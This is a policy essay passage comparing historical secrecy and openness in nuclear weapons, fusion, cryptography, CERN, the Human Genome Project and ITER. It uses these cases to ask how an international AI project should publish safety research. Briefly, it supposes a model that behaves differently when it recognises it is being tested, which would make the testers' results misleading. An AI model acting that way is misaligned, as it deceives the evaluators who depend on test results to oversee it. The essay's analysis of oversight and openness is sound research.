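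Army officials knew how much uranium-235 a bomb required and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium. In water, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, and Feynman went to inspect the Oak Ridge plant. He found dangers that Segrè had missed, including boxes of uranium stored on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations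 themselves and redesigned the plant so that a single stuck valve could not let uranium build up.

Feynman told this story long afterwards and gave himself the leading role, but the physics is simple and the mechanism is clear. The officials' safety argument followed from the facts they had, but they lacked one that was elementary at Los Alamos, and nobody at Oak Ridge knew enough to ask for it. Something similar could happen in an AI project that kept its training and testing teams apart. The trainers might notice that a model behaved differently when it recognised a test. If security rules stopped them from telling the testers, the testers would trust results that meant little.

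Discussion within Los Alamos was much freer. Newcomers heard lectures on everything the physicists had worked out so far. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, tested his ideas by arguing with Richard Feynman, who had just finished his doctorate. When Niels Bohr visited, he asked to talk with Feynman because the others were too respectful to point out his mistakes.

Even at Los Alamos, young soldiers ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then got permission for Feynman to tell them. They began to work at night and invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed. The explanation may not account for the whole increase, because Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in side projects,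 and the group had started to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, it is reasonable to think that people solve problems better when they know what the problem is.

Free discussion also gave spies more to steal. Klaus Fuchs, a friend from Feynman's dormitory, passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union. Knowing the danger did not prevent every accident, either. Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 received fatal doses of radiation at Los Alamos while experimenting by hand with the same piece of plutonium.

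### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan in July and tell his superior, Arthur Compton, according to Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969).

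The physicists checked the idea at once. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and that further work convinced Teller himself that the reaction could not spread. This is a good example of internal review, because a colleague had the expertise to find the mistake in a frightening claim.

The best-known written version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. It compares the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where the physicists were uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although they were only about 1.6 times as large at roughly 100 billion degrees, far hotter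 than any bomb could make a large volume of air. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

By then the public had already heard the main argument. In March 1946, Bethe explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star (Bethe, 1946). Even at 20 million degrees, the likeliest reactions would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least 10²⁶. This margin is much larger than the one in LA-602 because Bethe considered realistic temperatures and LA-602 covers extreme ones. Any physicist could now look for mistakes in his reasoning, but the first test had taken place eight months earlier. LA-602 stayed classified until 1973.

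The conclusion was right, so secrecy did not lead to a disaster in this case. But Ord criticises how the scientists reached it, because nobody outside the programme reviewed the wartime calculations and the people who did them wanted the bomb to work. He also doubts that a few scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was thorough enough.

He compares the calculation with the one for the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 5 megatons, but the actual explosion was three times as large. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, and it contributed more than the other form. Los Alamos had spent much longer on the Castle Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then. Nobody can know whether outside reviewers would have questioned the assumption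 about lithium, but the case shows that one correct answer is not enough to infer that internal review is reliable.

Ord suggests two safeguards compatible with wartime secrecy. One team could have been told to make the strongest possible case against going ahead, and another could have analysed the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. An AI project could require both before training or using a model that might be catastrophic. They would help less if all the teams shared a mistaken assumption, as could easily have happened with lithium-7.

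Secrecy also left the public unsure whom to believe. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that the scientists had accepted a risk of slightly less than three in a million. Bethe later denied that any such figure had existed and called ignition "simply impossible". Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated Buck's number in 1975, two years after LA-602 became public, so releasing the calculation had not ended the alarm. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory then strongly reassured the government, but in a classified letter.

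In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside a secret AGI project, with "fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists had well-tested theories of how nuclei behave and could show that their answer held even under pessimistic assumptions. Researchers have no comparable theory of how training shapes an AI system's aims, so a small group would find it harder to settle such a dispute by calculation, and it would matter more whether others could examine the evidence.

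### Speed, and the spread of the bomb

Centralisation sped up the work. After three years of slow progress, the programme received top priority and a new military head, Leslie Groves, in September 1942. It then delivered two kinds of bomb in less than three years, spending more than 100 times as much as it had in the previous three. The first bombs of each kind were ready within three days of each other.

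However, only about 8% of the money went on scientific work, and most of the rest paid for building and running plants. The project's speed is therefore better evidence that a single project can build quickly on a large scale than that it can speed up research. Fear that Germany would build a bomb first also helped speed the work, and an international project that included every major rival would lack that motive.

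The earlier, slow period was centralised too. In 1941 British scientists sent the United States a report explaining that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, because a slow-neutron design would blow itself apart too early. American researchers had overlooked this for two years. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the responsible committee, filed the report away and did not show it to his scientists for five months, until an Australian physicist, Mark Oliphant, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. Because the field was closed, one unresponsive official was enough to keep researchers from an important correction they could otherwise have read in a journal.

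The best argument for secrecy in this history is that it may have kept knowledge about the bomb from Germany and delayed its spread elsewhere. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, spent years persuading colleagues not to publish. Readers can use Ord's account to roughly compare the findings that scientists withheld with those they published.

| Finding | Published or withheld | What happened afterwards |
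|---|---|---|
| Splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction | A French team published it in April 1939, despite Szilard's request | Germany held a secret meeting on the subject a week later |
| Pure graphite works well in a reactor | Enrico Fermi withheld his measurements; Soviet scientists published theirs in 1940 | German scientists relied on a wrong measurement and never corrected it |
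| How to make neptunium, a step towards plutonium | American scientists published it in 1940 | Soviet scientists made use of it only in 1943, after spies had alerted them to plutonium |
| Plutonium could fuel a bomb | Louis Turner delayed his paper in 1940 at Szilard's request | Germany and Britain worked it out within about a year; Soviet scientists learned it from spies |
| By-products can "poison" a reactor and stop it | The US government deleted a sentence about it from its public report of 1945 | Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the deletion |

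Withholding Fermi's graphite measurements probably did the most to protect the Allies. Without graphite, German reactor research depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. But German scientists overlooked the Soviet measurements in a prominent journal, so they might have overlooked Fermi's too. Withholding a result is more likely to matter when it would correct a rival's mistake than when rivals are about to find the same thing themselves.

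Secrecy did much less to stop the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists guessed that an American project existed when the names of leading physicists vanished from the journals, and spies supplied much of the rest. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, although the country could have built one within a few years anyway. It also finds that the Manhattan Project's leaders prioritised avoiding political oversight at home over preventing espionage. Stalin knew more about the project than the US Congress did. An AI project could repeat this failure if its secrecy rules kept information from legislators and independent scientists more effectively than from foreign intelligence services.

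The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it would work, because no government wanted to spend a fortune on an impossible weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that secret, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. An AI project would likewise reveal that a new capability was possible as soon as it used it in public, even if it kept the method secret.

### Restricted data after 1946

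The US Congress made nuclear secrecy the default in peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. Patent secrecy orders, by contrast, now lapse unless an agency renews them.

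In 1954 Congress changed the law so that private companies could get access to restricted data for civilian reactors, but nuclear information remained secret by default. In 1979 the government relied on this rule when it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule could lawfully bind a private citizen who had never seen a secret document.

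If members of an exclusive AI project adopted a born-secret rule like the 1946 one for training methods, an outside safety researcher could break the law by publishing their own idea. The rule would also keep findings secret when officials were too busy or unsure to release them, whereas under ordinary classification those findings would be free to share until someone restricted them.

### Fusion research before and after 1958

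The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all classified their early work on controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei in a very hot gas, partly because neutrons from a fusion reactor could be used to make material for bombs. Each country therefore worked largely alone in the early 1950s. The three countries began to lift the restrictions in the mid-1950s and made most of their research public at a conference in Geneva in September 1958.

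Fusion research began to open up in April 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, gave a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. He warned that Soviet experiments had produced neutrons that looked like a sign of fusion in hot gas but had another cause. In January 1958 Harwell made almost the same mistake. It announced that its ZETA machine had produced neutrons, and its director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in the hot gas.

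The American physicist Lyman Spitzer publicly doubted this, because the gas did not seem hot enough. Basil Rose and colleagues at Harwell then measured the neutrons' energies in different directions and found that the neutrons came from a small number of particles accelerated by electric fields. Harwell withdrew its claim that May. Openness had not prevented the mistake, and Harwell's own staff made the decisive measurement. But the claim was public, so foreign experts could challenge it, and the correction took only four months.

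A later episode shows more clearly what access to a machine can add to published results. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that their T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped device, had heated gas to about 10 million degrees, much hotter than in comparable Western machines. Many Western researchers were sceptical, because the Soviet team had inferred the temperature from magnetic measurements, which a few unusually fast electrons could have distorted.

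Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet work, invited a British team to check the Soviet claim. The British brought about five tonnes of equipment to Moscow, fired a laser into the gas and measured the light its electrons scattered. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the spread reveals the temperature. The results, published in *Nature* in November 1969, confirmed the claim. Within a year Princeton had converted its largest fusion machine into a tokamak, and other laboratories soon built their own.

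Here outsiders confirmed a result instead of finding an error. Their confirmation was valuable because it redirected research in several countries, which ten years of open publication had not done. Sceptics needed people they trusted to measure the actual machine with their own instruments. An international AI project could expect the same reaction to a published safety case. Outsiders might reasonably withhold judgement until a team they chose had tested the model using the team's own methods.

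It is harder to tell whether openness made fusion research faster. After 1958 scientists could stop repeating one another's work, but the physics proved much more difficult than they had hoped, and no large closed programme continued for comparison. Secrecy may even have helped by keeping approaches varied. While the three countries worked apart, they developed different kinds of machine, including the tokamak, which Soviet physicists conceived in the early 1950s. After 1969 much of the field moved to the tokamak, and variety fell as it had in the programming contest.

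### Secret and public cryptography

Cryptography resembles AI safety research more than bomb design does, because a cipher is only useful if it withstands attack, and researchers make ciphers safer by trying to break them. Until the 1970s, intelligence agencies did most of the advanced work in cryptography.

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the original primes. Malcolm Williamson added a second method in 1974. Academic researchers in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, published equivalent methods in 1976 and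 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its discoveries only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Secrecy delayed the public discovery of public-key cryptography by a few years at most, since outsiders had the same idea independently. Publication had a much larger effect on how the idea was used. Academics and companies made it the basis of secure communication on the internet, while GCHQ, as far as is publicly known, made little early use of it. The slow computers of the early 1970s explain some of this neglect, but secrecy also meant that few people inside the agency knew of the idea and nobody outside could suggest a use for it.

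The US National Security Agency (NSA) worried that academic cryptography would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1978 the US government imposed patent secrecy orders on two civilian inventions, then lifted them after protests. In 1981 a committee of the American Council on Education, with NSA participation, recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. One committee member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary and harmful. Cryptographers continued to publish, and the field grew quickly.

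Voluntary review left researchers free to publish, but the NSA often could not explain an objection without revealing what it wanted to hide. An AI project that asked outside researchers to hold back a paper would have the same problem. Without being told the reason, the researchers would have to trust the reviewers, and they could easily ignore the request.

Withholding a discovery can protect some people while exposing others, as happened with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977. IBM's designers had found a powerful way of attacking ciphers by 1974 and strengthened DES against it. They kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, which feared that publication would reduce the American lead in cryptography. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. In the meantime, designers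 who didn't know about the attack had produced other ciphers, including FEAL, which was published in Japan in 1987 and proved very vulnerable to it.

The internal experts had done excellent safety work, and DES users benefited without knowing why. Everyone else had to wait more than 15 years to learn about the attack that DES had been designed to resist. If an AI project found a hidden weakness in a common training method and repaired only its own models, other developers would be like FEAL's designers, building systems without knowing about a weakness that others had already found.

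The Clipper chip let an outsider test a secret government system directly. The US government announced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data that investigators could use to identify the chip and recover the conversation's key. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a check.

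The cipher, Skipjack, was classified. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study it, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to breaking it. Their interim report covered the cipher's strength but not whether users could bypass the system for holding keys.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype device based on the same system as the US government's Clipper chip. The device sent a block of data with each communication so that investigators could identify the key held by the government, and it used a checksum to verify the block. Blaze had no access to the secret cipher, but he worked out that the checksum was only 16 bits long, which meant a random block would pass once in every 65,536 attempts on average. The device could test about 26 blocks a second, so a user could find a false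 block in about 42 minutes, then use the government's strong encryption without giving investigators anything useful. The flaw did not let anyone read other people's calls, but it defeated the purpose of holding the keys. The chip sold badly for several reasons, including opposition from companies and civil liberties groups, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

Blaze succeeded with the kind of query access that MacAskill's treaty would let outsiders buy. The five experts had seen the secret design but reported on a narrower question, while Blaze could choose what to test and publish what he found. The US government declassified Skipjack in 1998, and within a year outside cryptographers had published an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack did not break the full cipher, so the experts' conclusion still stood, but people without security clearances could now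 see how narrow the safety margin was.

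## Open international programmes: CERN, the Human Genome Project and ITER

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 as a physics laboratory that had to publish its results, at a time when governments still classified their research on fusion. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, released new data within about a day. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shares its technology among seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

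These programmes are good evidence that several governments can fund research together and leave it open. Their histories also show the conditions under which those governments accepted openness, which may not hold for AI.

### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character" and bans work for military purposes. The ban made the duty to publish much easier to accept, because it excluded most of what a government would want to hide.

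CERN's member states promised less openness for themselves than for the laboratory. They must help scientists and technical information move between countries, but each may withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if shared. A government could therefore fund an open laboratory in Geneva while keeping its weapons research at home secret.

Seifert, who supports a CERN for AI, thinks the United States encouraged CERN partly because a European centre without reactors would occupy the continent's physicists while doing little to spread nuclear weapons. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, but it is consistent with CERN's convention, which provides for particle accelerators and no reactor.

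The duty to publish is also hard to remove. Every member has to accept an amendment in writing, and each has one vote in CERN's Council however much it pays. Under MacAskill's treaty, the United States could presumably decide alone what to publish. A clause like CERN's would let even the smallest member of an AI project block a move to secrecy, but also a sensible new restriction after a dangerous publication. That gives governments a reason to refuse such a clause.

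CERN requires its authors to make their papers free to read and reuse immediately, but the data come out later. Under a 2020 policy, the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, begin releasing data for outside research about five years after collecting them, so that the people who built the detectors can use them first.

### How the experiments check their own papers

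The two largest LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, each have about 3,000 scientific authors, and no paper appears until many of them have had a chance to object. A small team writes a detailed internal note on its analysis. In many searches for new particles, the team fixes its method before looking at the part of the data where the particle would appear, so it cannot adjust the method to get the result it wants. Colleagues who did not take part then question the team, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft, in a process that can take months.

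Reviewers at CERN check papers for mistakes, whereas reviewers in an AI project would also check whether publishing a paper would be dangerous. No government can veto an individual CERN paper. CERN's ATLAS and CMS experiments use different detectors and analyse their data separately, so CERN can check a discovery even though nobody else has a comparable accelerator. Both experiments found the Higgs boson independently before announcing it in July 2012. Ord recommends the same kind of separate second analysis for catastrophic risks.

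Careful review does not prevent false alarms. In December 2015 CERN's ATLAS and CMS experiments both reported a small excess of photon pairs that might have come from an unknown particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers on it before new data showed in August 2016 that it was a chance fluctuation. The false alarm wasted some effort but did physicists little harm. A false alarm about an AI model might lead governments to stop using it, so the managers of an AI project would be more tempted to wait for certainty before publishing.

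### How a war interrupted publication

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 divided the LHC collaborations over whether their papers should name Russian institutes. DESY, a German physics laboratory with scientists in both ATLAS and CMS, banned publications with co-authors from those institutes, according to *Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023). *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) reports that the collaborations put their publications on hold. The experiments still released results as preprints (papers not yet accepted by a journal), but without the usual author lists.

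The dispute lasted about a year. Under the compromise of early 2023, Russian scientists kept their names on the papers, but the words "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaced the names of their institutes. Journals received the full list of institutes privately, and the papers no longer included acknowledgements of Russian funding agencies. Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) proposed similar wording to the board of COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment, for scientists from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory near Moscow. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, chose the simpler solution of leaving out everyone's institute and identifying authors by personal code numbers.

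Van Mechelen spoke for a group that opposes sanctions on science, so he is not neutral, but his detailed account of the rules shows that the dispute was not about physics. CERN's convention requires publication but sets no deadline, and a disagreement about a line under the authors' names was enough to delay journal publication. Preprints limited the harm to science. Young researchers, who need journal papers to get jobs, probably lost the most.

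In June 2022 the CERN Council said that one country's aggression against another ran counter to CERN's values (European Physical Society, *CERN Council declares its intention to terminate cooperation agreements*). CERN (2023) then announced that it would let its five-year agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. Relations with Russian institutes ended that day, but Russian citizens employed elsewhere could continue to work at CERN.

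About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, including several hundred from JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for one more year. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of planned equipment.

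JINR kept its separate agreement, but it cannot start new joint projects or send new people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, objects that JINR works with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for supporting the military. Hannes Jung, a physicist at DESY, values the agreement as a remaining channel between the two sides.

CERN ended its cooperation with Russia 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine, and its staff used that time to pass on knowledge and find jobs for people who could not safely go home. An AI project might have much less time, because a departing member could take training methods with it. The project could still exclude institutes rather than nationalities, as CERN did, which would be fairer to individual scientists than the good-standing rule in MacAskill's treaty.

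### Releasing the human genome within 24 hours

In February 1996 the heads of the Human Genome Project's main sequencing laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to release every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours. They also agreed to publish finished sequences immediately and to leave all the sequences in the public domain. American funders had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data. Fast release helped laboratories in different countries avoid sequencing the same region twice, and it made the raw sequence harder to patent.

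The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were the main funders enforcing the Bermuda Principles, which they did by making data release a condition of their grants. No treaty or court backed the principles, but a laboratory that held back data risked losing its next grant. German officials planned to let companies see their data about three months early, but dropped the plan after the project's other partners objected.

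The Human Genome Project's funders could easily tell when a laboratory failed to release data on time, because they knew which part of the genome it was working on and the public databases showed what had arrived and when. Most safety research has no output as standardised as genome sequences, but some does. An AI project could promise to release scores on agreed safety tests, or incident reports, within a fixed number of days. It would have to exempt tests whose results could help someone build a weapon.

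Fast release was less attractive to the people who produced the data, because others could publish an analysis first. In 2003 funders and scientists meeting in Fort Lauderdale reaffirmed immediate release but asked users to let the producers publish the first overall analysis. This arrangement relied on users' courtesy, which may not be enough where large profits are at stake.

### What competition with Celera changed

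In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a new company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years for a fraction of the public project's $3 billion budget. Within days, the Wellcome Trust promised to double its funding for the public project. That autumn the project's leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and planned a rough draft for 2001. In March 1999 they brought the draft forward to spring 2000.

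The public Human Genome Project and its private competitor, Celera, both announced drafts in June 2000. The public draft had about 150,000 gaps, and fewer than 400 remained by April 2003, when the project declared the sequence finished. Competition changed how fast the laboratories worked and also led them to prioritise a rough draft of the whole genome over finished sequences of some parts.

It is hard to know how much Celera accelerated the Human Genome Project. Much faster sequencing machines also came on the market in those years, and both sides bought them from Celera's sister company. But the public project changed its schedule so soon after Venter's announcement that the competition must have had some effect. An exclusive AI project would have no such competitor to speed up its safety research.

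The competition also favoured Celera, which could download the public data every day and add them to its own while charging for access to its database. In the study mentioned earlier, Williams found that scientists later did less follow-on work on genes that only Celera had sequenced. The public project accepted this disadvantage because a competitor could at worst make money from its data. Publishing AI training methods carries a greater risk, because a covert project could use them to build a dangerous model.

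### Why ITER is late

ITER's founders promised less openness than CERN's. The ITER Agreement requires the organisation to publish its scientific results, but allows it a reasonable time to obtain patents or other protection first. The reactor is unfinished, so nobody has yet seen how the members will apply this rule to its main results.

When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start in 2016 and construction to cost €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The table shows how the schedule has changed since. The last row refers to the mixture of two forms of hydrogen that ITER needs to produce large amounts of fusion power.

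| Milestone | Expected in 2006 | Schedule of 2016 | Schedule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2016 | 2025, as a brief test | 2034, followed by 27 months of research |
| Magnets at full energy | – | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel | – | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's first operation has slipped by 18 years since 2006. The change between the last two schedules is smaller than it looks, because the new one drops a test of little scientific value and starts with a more complete machine (ITER, 2024). The ITER Council has so far backed the 2024 schedule as a working plan, according to ITER's report on the Council's 35th meeting.

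Becoulet, a senior ITER official, attributes the new schedule to late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. The late deliveries included parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas. Nuclear Engineering International adds that engineers needed time to align the vessel and replaced the planned beryllium lining with tungsten. These explanations come mostly from ITER, which has an incentive to emphasise Covid over failures in its own management.

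A 2013 outside assessment of ITER, led by the American research manager William Madia, called for a new director-general, fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and a realistic schedule. Some of the same problems evidently remained nine years later. When Pietro Barabaschi became director-general in 2022, he began reforms to simplify management and improve quality control and reporting, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035*.

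The way members contribute to ITER has probably caused more delay than slow voting, since the ITER Agreement lets the Council settle most questions by a vote weighted by contributions if it cannot reach consensus. Members supply most of the reactor as finished parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn the technology. The central organisation then has to fit together components from factories it does not control. If seven members each had an independent 80% chance of delivering an essential part on time, the chance of all seven parts arriving on time would be only 21%.

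Other large projects suggest that the number of governments involved does not fully explain ITER's delay. CERN's members also had to agree on the LHC, but they paid mainly in cash, and one management placed most of the contracts. The accelerator still started three years late, in 2008, and an accident days later stopped it for another year. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, involved only one government, yet it opened more than five years late and cost roughly three times its original estimate.

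An AI project could avoid some of ITER's problems. Chatham House points out that AI chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory could add them much faster than earlier scientific projects could build their machines. It could buy them with a common budget and use the first ones before the rest arrived. But members might insist on supplying their own chips, software and buildings, which would recreate ITER's problem. Frazier (2024) notes in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* that CERN's members contribute without a guarantee that their money will return to their own economies. Governments that want AI industries of their own may be less willing to do so.

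ITER has been more stable than CERN in that it has kept Russia as a full member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia remains because the rules do not allow the other members to remove it, and that it contributes 9.1% of the project and supplies a large magnet coil and devices for heating the gas. Olena Lapenko, a Ukrainian analyst, objects that this gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses. European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026), a summary of her article, reports her argument that CERN's break with Russia proves that political will matters more than legal obstacles.

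The comparison is not quite fair, since Russia was only an observer at CERN and its agreement was about to expire. Still, founders of an AI project would also have to decide whether members can expel one another. If members cannot, a political crisis is less likely to cut off researchers, but a hostile government may keep its access to the project's methods.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

CERN is open largely because particle physics has little direct military or commercial use. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes JINR's promise to use its results only for peaceful purposes, and similar rules at some German universities. An AI project could adopt such a rule, but a model that helps a company write software may also help an army plan an attack. Frazier doubts that governments would hand over data and experts for a purely scientific mission when they regard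 AI as part of their defence. CERN could give away the World Wide Web in 1993 because it had no plan to make money from it. An AI laboratory that relied partly on licence fees would find it much harder to give away its work.

CERN's main tool is also very hard to copy. The LHC lies in a tunnel 27 kilometres long, and a rival who read every paper about it would still need many years and billions of francs to build another. CERN therefore loses no control by publishing. By contrast, the weights of a large AI model can fit on an ordinary hard drive, and others can use a published training method on their own chips.

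The cost of accelerators also persuaded governments to join. Several members closed or reduced their own physics laboratories and sent the people and money to CERN, according to Frazier. The United States began building a larger collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. In AI, several companies can already afford to build frontier models, so having only one project would require stopping them.

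CERN's members want the same results. When physicists found the Higgs boson, sharing the discovery left no member worse off. Frazier adds that CERN's founders were neighbours with similar aims, while many countries now want to lead in AI. South Korea, for instance, has said it intends to be among the top three. Members of an AI project would all want safe models, but each might prefer to have the most capable ones first.

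Safety findings fit the analogy with CERN better than other AI research does. A test that reveals deception is useful to every member, and no member loses much if a rival uses it too. A safety-only institute could therefore follow CERN's rules more closely than a project that builds frontier models could.

### Open research beside secured models

Supporters of a CERN for AI reply that a laboratory can keep most research open while securing only the dangerous models, as in the two-tier CFG design. They can point out that CERN's founders also kept their laboratory open by excluding the most sensitive work.

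But the founders left that work to other institutions. A physicist at CERN did not need to visit a weapons laboratory to study particles, but many AI safety researchers need to examine the secured models themselves. The reply is therefore convincing for research on test methods, datasets and weaker models, and much less convincing for research on the most capable models.

CERN's way of handling visitors may be more useful here than its rule on publication. Most of the roughly 12,000 researchers who take part in its work are employed elsewhere and bring their experiments to its accelerator. An AI laboratory could likewise keep the weights on its own computers, run experiments designed by outsiders, and let them take the results away after a security check. The accelerator is too large and expensive to steal or copy, but the weights would need very good security to protect them, since one theft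 could end the arrangement permanently.

The founding treaty could also protect the visitors' right to publish. It might give reviewers 30 days to name a specific danger in a paper, with automatic release if they named none, and require unanimous consent to change the rule. Governments that feared leaks would probably want papers withheld until a reviewer had approved them.

Frazier does not expect governments to share enough for any of this to work. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would need far less money and no frontier models of its own, so countries could set it up much sooner. However, it could assess only the research that developers and governments let it see.

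## How safety research is published and shared in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers already decide which of their safety research to publish. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders received much of this research late, only in part, or through a reviewer who had agreed to keep some of it confidential. An international project with strict publication rules might therefore reduce openness less than its critics fear, and one with good arrangements for outside access could make safety research more open than it is now.

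### What companies publish and withhold

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the company now holds some papers back for six months and requires several approvals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing its transformer paper today.

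The embargo seems aimed at commercially valuable methods, so a paper on detecting deception might not fall under it. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also claimed DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weaker, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety researchers would want to see both. The claims come from unnamed staff and don't show how many papers DeepMind delayed.

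OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, so a six-month embargo on a finding about GPT-5 would have ended after the newer model came out. Requiring several approvals could also create the bias towards secrecy that Gross found in wartime patent review.

Companies have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not yet published a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming" a week earlier. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research system weeks late. Outsiders using these models in the meantime could not check how the developers had tested them.

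The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies' disclosures on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This drop in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. Four of the 13 companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) were also new to the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

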